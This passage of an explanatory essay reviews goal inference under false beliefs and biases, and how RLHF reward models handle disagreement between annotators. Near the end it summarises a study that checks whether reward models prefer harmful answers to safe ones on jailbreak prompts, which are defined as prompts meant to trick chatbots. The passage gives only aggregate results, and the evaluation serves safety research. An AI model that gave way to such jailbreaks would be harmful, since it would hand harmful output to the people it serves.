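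The lead over exact inference is small, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had tuned the algorithm to resemble people's answers. Clearer evidence comes from the rounds where some completions made no sense given the moves. In those rounds, both people and the algorithm were considerably more accurate than word completion alone, so people seem to check their guesses against the player's actions.

The player was always spelling an English word, so the dictionary always contained the true goal. The algorithm searches a large set efficiently, but it would model someone who was only trying to build the tallest possible tower as spelling a word badly.

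Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) try to do without a dictionary of candidate goals in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. They build on assistance games, in which an agent serves a goal that only the person knows. In standard versions, the person has one fixed goal from a known set. In their *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, the person has a collection of plain-language goals that can grow, shrink and change. A shopper may begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to "vanilla cake for 12", and add "no dairy" when the agent asks a question. The reward is the number of current goals that the agent satisfies.

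Exact inference is impossible here, so the researchers use a language model in a method called GOOD. After each round of conversation, the model proposes sets of goals, including goals the user has only implied, and discards unlikely ones. In one version, it then compares the remaining sets two at a time. The more likely set gets two wins and the other gets two losses. If the model finds both equally likely, each gets one win, and if it finds both equally unlikely, each gets one loss. A set's score is

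wins / (wins + losses)

For example, a set that is ahead three times, behind once, and tied once with another likely set has 7 wins and 2 losses, for a score of 0.78. GOOD also accounts for how uncertain each score is.

The rule for two unlikely sets is useful when the true goal is missing, because it lets GOOD give every candidate a low score, which Bayes' rule can't do. The agent can also ask the user about the sets that scored poorly.

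Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. They report that it served users' wishes better than agents that didn't keep an explicit record of goals. But the users were simulated, and a language model judged the results, with some checks by people. The tests may therefore provide little evidence about users whose goals wouldn't occur to a language model. The researchers don't claim that GOOD will converge on the right goals.

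GOOD ranks new goals using the same conversation that suggested them, so only the user's later statements are new evidence. These statements can't cleanly refute a goal, because the user is allowed to change her mind. If a shopper who seemed to want a cheap cake asks for expensive chocolate, the agent may have misunderstood her earlier, or she may now want something else. GOOD can't use her actions to decide between these explanations, because it updates its beliefs from dialogue alone, according to *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), which compares its own method with GOOD.

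### Sensible actions under false beliefs

An odd action doesn't require a new goal if the agent is wrong about the world. In 2018, Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You’re Going?*, looked for beliefs that would make a person's actions sensible. Their observer first watches her do tasks whose goals it knows. The value of an action to her is

Q(s,a) = average of [R(s,a,s′) + γ × V(s′)]

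where V(s′) is the value of the next situation. Most methods average over what really happens next, but this one averages over what she expects to happen. Since the observer knows the reward R, it can adjust her expectations until the Boltzmann formula makes her actions as probable as possible. It then uses those expectations to infer what she wants in new tasks.

Watching a person do one known task isn't enough to work out what she believes about the controls. If she is trying to reach a landing pad, the belief that every button takes her straight there would explain anything she presses. Using several tasks with different landing pads rules this out, because a single set of beliefs has to fit them all. The researchers also tried assuming that she has only mixed up the controls, so that she expects each button to do what some other button does.

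In a simulated gridworld, an observer that assumed misinformed agents had correct beliefs failed to learn their goals. An observer that learned the agents' beliefs before their goals succeeded. A third observer tried to learn both at the same time and did much worse than the second, though still better than chance.

Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*. The belief that best explained their actions was that the game ran more slowly than it did, which matches their tendency to act as if gravity were weaker than it was. The researchers then had a program use these inferred beliefs to help the players. Each time someone pressed a button, the program worked out where they expected the spacecraft to go and chose the action that would take it there. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried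 out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign that they had inferred the beliefs accurately, since nobody can check what the players believed. But the help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which may have made the game easier whatever the players believed. They compared the help only with no help, so the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

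A missing goal can cause trouble here too, because the observer has to know the goals of the practice tasks. If a player hovers because she enjoys it, the observer may conclude that she misjudges the engine.

An observer that understands an agent's error can learn more from it than from perfect behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational agent avoids a hole whatever it values, so the observer learns nothing about its goal from its moves. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer what it wants.

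### Learning biases from data

People make many kinds of errors besides false beliefs about what their actions will do. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid assuming a particular kind in advance. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, the rule that turns a reward function into actions, so that it could learn whatever biases the demonstrator had.

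Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this can't work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, and then tried two additions to that assumption. In one, the observer knew the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations. In the other, it knew none of the rewards, but started with a network that imitated an optimal agent and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

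The demonstrators were simulated agents in gridworlds. Some were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, and half of them also had Boltzmann noise. The researchers scored each inferred goal by having an optimal planner pursue it and measuring the percentage of the maximum true reward the planner earned. Averaged over 12 kinds of demonstrator, both ways of learning the biases scored more than 85%. With the same kind of network, assuming Boltzmann demonstrators gave 80% and assuming optimal ones gave 67%.

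But the neural network was an imperfect planner. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98% and the learned planners about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their results support this for demonstrators without noise, but with noisy demonstrators the exact planner sometimes earned as little as 8.7%, while the network that had learned from known rewards never earned less than 79%.

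The study also shows that a test on fresh data isn't always enough. The researchers moved the walls of the gridworlds, kept the rewards the same, and checked how often each observer predicted the demonstrator's next action. The table gives the results for an optimal demonstrator.

| Observer's planner | True reward earned | Actions predicted in new gridworlds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 98.1% | 25.7% |
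| Learned, with some rewards known | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned from scratch, with no rewards known | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The observer that predicted best had learned almost nothing useful about the goal. Its planner didn't have to be close to optimal, so the observer could combine a wrong reward function with a wrong planner and still predict well, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's negated split. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure here because several actions are often equally good. No one appears to have since run this comparison with human demonstrators.

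### Separate noise for the plan and the hand

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, use a simpler account of error, with one noise parameter for choosing a plan and another for carrying it out. Their robot learns a task from one to three demonstrations. A model that processes images and text writes candidate goals as short programs, such as one for putting utensils upright in a pot in order of size. The robot then scores each candidate by

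P(movement | goal) = Σ P(movement | plan) × P(plan | goal)

where the sum runs over possible plans. The parameter β_plan controls how strongly the person favours good plans, and β_traj controls how closely their movements follow an efficient path. A good plan is one that has many easy ways to carry it out, because people tend to avoid plans that only work if everything goes right.

Suppose a man with a shaky hand carries a mug to a coaster by way of the sink, and the detour adds 3 to the cost of the plan. An observer with a single β must set it low, say to 0.2, to allow for the shaking. The detour is then about 0.55 times as probable as the direct plan, so it hardly needs explaining. If the observer instead uses separate values, 0.2 for β_traj and 2 for β_plan, the detour is only about 1/400 as probable as the direct plan. The observer can still treat the shaking as noise, but it now has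 reason to think the man wanted something at the sink.

In a simulation with 25 tasks about arranging objects, the inferred goals led to the right behaviour in new scenes 30% of the time after one demonstration and 59% after three. When the model that wrote the programs judged them without the planner, the success rate after three demonstrations was 22%. On four tasks with a real robot arm, success after three demonstrations was 57% with the planner's scores and 10% without them. Both comparisons were with versions that didn't use the planner's scores at all, so they don't show how much the second noise parameter helped.

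The robot scores each program on the same demonstrations that prompted it. It favours programs with specific requirements if the demonstrations meet them. If only one in 20 easy ways of putting down a mug keeps it upright, a single upright mug favours "put it down upright" over "put it down" by 20 to 1. One upright mug could be luck, but three raise the odds to 8,000 to 1. Zandonati and colleagues tested the chosen programs in new scenes, but the robot has no new demonstrations to check them against before it acts.

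### One push, two explanations

Suppose the woman pushes the arm away from her laptop even though the cup is empty. The robot knows only that she doesn't want anything to get wet, so it can't explain the push. She may have a goal that is missing from the robot's candidates, such as not wanting objects held over the laptop in case they fall. Or she may only want to keep things dry and wrongly believe that the cup is full.

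The robot should learn a new feature if its candidates leave out the person's goal, but tell her that the cup is empty if she falsely believes it is full. If it confuses the two cases, it will either steer empty cups around the laptop for no reason or keep carrying things over the laptop against her wishes.

Watching more of the same trips won't help. If she pushes on 90% of them under either explanation, each new push leaves the odds unchanged. The observer can tell the two explanations apart by checking whether she still pushes after watching the robot turn the cup upside down. She will push as often as before if she doesn't want anything above the laptop, but she should almost always stop if she was only worried about a spill. If there is still a 10% chance that she pushes in that case, a push favours the missing goal by 9 to 1, and no push favours the false belief by the same ratio.

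The robot could also watch her in a task that doesn't involve the laptop, in the spirit of Reddy and colleagues. If she thinks the cup is full, she will probably hold it level when she carries it to the sink.

*From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (Uchiyama, 2026) suggests another possibility, that the observer doesn't know enough about how the world works. An observer that has never heard of the postal service can't explain why someone puts a letter in a box, however many goals and beliefs it considers. Similarly, the robot's arm may be leaking oil without the robot knowing. The woman would then have a correct belief and a goal the robot knows about, but she would keep pushing after seeing the empty cup, just as she would if her goal were missing from the robot's candidates. To find out, the robot would have to inspect its own arm or ask her.

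## What happens when reward models for language models treat disagreement as noise?

The robot could ask the woman why she pushed its arm, but companies that train language models often can't ask people why they chose as they did, because they pool many people's choices without recording who made each one.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people known as annotators read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common way to train a reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula:

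P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r is the score. This is the Boltzmann model for two options, with β fixed at 1. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable.

### One score for everyone

The formula does not include who is judging or what they are looking for. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, and 40% always prefer the gentle one. A reward model can match this split by scoring the blunt answer 0.41 higher. But the scores would be the same if every annotator slightly preferred the blunt answer and chose the gentle one by mistake 40% of the time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the formula can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores.

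Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, or a lapse of attention. The term covers both omitted features, like the person sitting near the cup, and random slips.

Some researchers describe all disagreement between annotators as noise. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists several things annotators may value, such as detail or strict refusals, and says that differences in what they value make the training data noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that close to 50% of the labels are noisy in the worst of the common RLHF datasets it examines. Some of those labels may be choices that the annotators would stand by.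 But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes choose without having any preference, so part of the disagreement probably is noise.

### How the fit settles a disagreement

With three answers, the fit can misrepresent what annotators want. Suppose 60% of them rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. They always choose according to their ranking and compare all three pairs equally often. The best-fitting scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, which puts B first even though 60% of annotators prefer A to B.

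| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A wins both of its comparisons by 60 to 40, but the model ranks B first. It also predicts that 58% of annotators will choose B over A, when only 40% do.

This happens because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. Otherwise, raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. An answer with a higher score also has a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the answers by their actual average win rates, which are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B (the average of 0.4 and 1) and 0.2 for C.

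Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for any kind of hidden context, the reward model ranks answers by their average win rate, a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give any answer any score. The result can be worse if the model can only weight a fixed list of features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* cites a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues that such a model can violate unanimity by ranking one answer above another that everyone prefers to it.

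*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) says that the fit describes a "mythical" user. In the example, this user likes B best and often makes mistakes, although every real annotator was perfectly consistent.

A developer with many labels comparing A with B would notice that the 42% prediction was wrong. But *ResponseRank* (2025) treats a single label per comparison as typical of RLHF, and one label can't show a 60-40 split. Also, if a prompt has only two answers, the formula can match any split.

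The ranking also depends on which pairs the annotators see. If they compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the model puts A first, although nobody has changed their mind. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which raising one answer's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. The problem remains even with an unlimited number of comparisons. Their example concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but they say that similar reasoning applies to RLHF.

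Annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. The 60% who want A could pretend to prefer C to B. B's average win rate would then fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and A would come first with 0.6.

### When a compromise is acceptable

Putting B first isn't obviously wrong, since 40% of annotators rank A last and none rank B last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count favours options that many people find acceptable.

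Whether B is better than A depends on how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose the majority values A at 1 and C at 0, and the minority values B at 1 and A at 0. If the majority values B at 0.9, B averages 0.94 and A averages 0.60. If the majority values B at 0.1, B averages 0.46 and A is better. The annotators make the same choices in both cases, so the fitted scores are the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by their average value using only comparisons with hidden context.

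They also describe a case where the single score works well. Suppose the differences between how much each person values an answer and how much people value it on average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Then, for most ordinary distributions, the fit ranks answers by their average value, so treating the differences as noise does not harm the ranking. Small differences in taste about wording could roughly meet these conditions.

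The fitted reward model can be wrong when people disagree much more about some answers than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users don't need the grant and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about it, while the other 20% gain 20. Mentioning the grant gains 3.2 units on average, but 80% of users prefer an answer that leaves it out, so the reward model learns to give answers that mention it a lower score. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't conclude that strong preferences should always win, since serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

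Shirali and colleagues found that the single score can also favour an answer that few people like much. In their example, a third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. For another third, the values for long and short are swapped, and the rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 on average and medium ones 1, but medium summaries get the highest score. Their lead is tiny, since they win only about 50.3% of their comparisons, but a chatbot that always gave the highest-scoring answer would write only medium summaries.

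### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability of a choice is

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / sqrt(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels. To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, they calculate

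r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average predicted variance)

An r² of 1 means that the answers explain all the variation in scores, and lower values mean that hidden context explains more of it.

They tested this in 2023 on a dataset in which half the labels say which answer is more helpful and half say which is less harmful. The reward models weren't given which question each annotator had answered. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. With the other version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. So the method detected that the combined data mixed two aims. But the two versions gave quite different values for the same data, so, as with β, it is hard to tell whether a value is low without another to compare it with.

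They also looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each jailbreak, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious models in the table score an answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution instead of its mean.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
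|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution made the models slightly worse at avoiding harmful answers until the researchers also made them cautious. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, because it is helpful but dangerous, and a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its bottom 1% point is −3.7, compared with −0.7 for the refusal, so ranking answers by that point favors the refusal.

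The cautious models' helpfulness accuracy was about two percentage points lower than the single score's. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train chatbots with them. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the jailbreak test with newer models.

Caution suits this case because one of the mixed aims was to avoid harm. But caution would make the result worse in the Pell Grant example. People disagree strongly about whether they want to read about the grant, so a cautious reward model would score the answer about it even lower than the standard reward model does.

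Fang and colleagues also found that choices can't determine the scale of the predicted means and standard deviations. Doubling all of them leaves every choice probability unchanged, just as doubling the weights and halving β did for the paths. This doesn't affect r², because the factor cancels out. To fix the scale, they add two rough labels for whether an answer clears a low bar and a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 1, an answer that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it clears the low bar only 69% of the time and the high bar still 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

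In 2026, Fang and colleagues reported that this method consistently beat the alternatives on four datasets with many split votes, both at modelling preferences and at training language models. But the extra labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, which may account for some of the gain. Fang and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Frick, in which a mean-and-variance model without such labels performed only about as well as Bradley-Terry.

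### Asking the same person twice

A large predicted variance could mean that people firmly disagree about an answer or that each of them is unsure. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no method can distinguish these cases using only anonymous choices between two answers. An even split could come from two camps with opposite views, people who choose at random, or people who would rather not choose.

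Asking the same person twice helps separate lasting disagreement between people from randomness in each person's choices. Suppose 60% of annotators always choose the blunt answer and 40% always choose the gentle one. Two different annotators will disagree 48% of the time, but none will contradict themselves. If every annotator instead chooses at random, picking the blunt answer 60% of the time, they will contradict themselves as often as they disagree with each other, 48% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates measures lasting disagreement. A developer can also let annotators abstain to find out how many would rather not choose.

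The proof assumes that annotators decide afresh each time. If people remember their first choice and repeat it, they will seem more certain than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data. When they matched the ordinary choices across cases, a rule that used only those choices did little better than chance at deciding whether to average out a disagreement, personalise the answers, or ask for more information. With repeated questions and the option to abstain, it usually decided correctly.

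A reward model that tracks individual annotators can still treat disagreement as noise if it assumes that they all have the same goal. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes models that fit a separate noise level for each annotator and give less weight to unreliable ones. Suppose nine annotators always choose the shorter answer and a tenth always chooses the longer one. If the model scores answers the same way for everyone, it fits best when it treats the tenth annotator's choices as random and ignores them.

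Some models also allow negative reliability, to account for annotators who deliberately give wrong answers. Such a model would reverse the tenth annotator's choices and count them as further evidence that short answers are better. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that reversing the signs of all the scores and reliabilities leaves the fit unchanged. This is the same ambiguity as in Armstrong and Mindermann's negated split.

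### For and against replacing the single score

Gölz and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case against the single score. They compare the average value that users get from a trained model with the best average that anyone could achieve. Each user's values lie between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliably they choose what they prefer. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee that the best possible average is less than

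(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

times the average it achieves. For β = 5, this is 2.53, so even the best method may achieve only 39% of what was possible. When developers also require the model to stay close to its original behaviour, as they usually do, the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with β and can even be unlimited.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback comes close to the limit in both settings. It looks for a mixture of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other answer. With the three answers above, it would choose A. But if the majority only slightly prefers A to B, A is a worse choice than B on average. So Nash learning doesn't always do better, even though its worst case is better.

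Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, defend the single score. To explain why RLHF works well in practice despite violating basic principles of voting, they prove that under mild assumptions it respects majority preferences between pairs of answers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) says the proof assumes that a single person labels each comparison, which seems to be common. But it also cites a result by Liu and colleagues that, as the number of annotators grows, majority preferences will almost certainly contain cycles. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can agree with all three.

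How much a more complex reward model helps may depend on how varied the annotators are. *PrefMoE* (2026) compares a reward model made of several specialised parts with one that has a single shared part. In simulated control tasks, the difference was negligible with 10 annotators but substantial with 100, although the total number of comparisons was the same. A method that filters out corrupted labels also got worse as the number of annotators grew, because it does not target genuine differences in preference. These tasks involved simulated movement, so the results may not carry over to language models.

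Developers could also keep the single score but collect more information. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each comparison with a second one by the same annotator can improve DPO. If every type of user labels every comparison, DPO-style training can find the policy that is best on average, but only by discarding the comparisons on which the types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids discarding these comparisons but takes more resources.

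In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) suggest recording how long annotators take to choose. They assume that a person gathers evidence until it clearly favours one option, so people with stronger preferences tend to decide faster. If the majority took a long time to choose A over B and the minority chose B quickly, this would suggest that annotators value B more on average. They prove that response times can reveal the average preference even if every annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice.

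The proof assumes that all annotators need the same amount of evidence before they decide, so a generally hasty person could seem to have strong preferences. The method worked on simulated data and on a dataset of choices between sooner and later rewards, where a fit to the choices alone remained biased. Echenique and colleagues haven't tested it on language models, and they say that standard datasets don't record response times. But according to *ResponseRank*, at least one dataset, MultiPref, does. It includes the time annotators spent on 10,461 comparisons, each with labels from four people.
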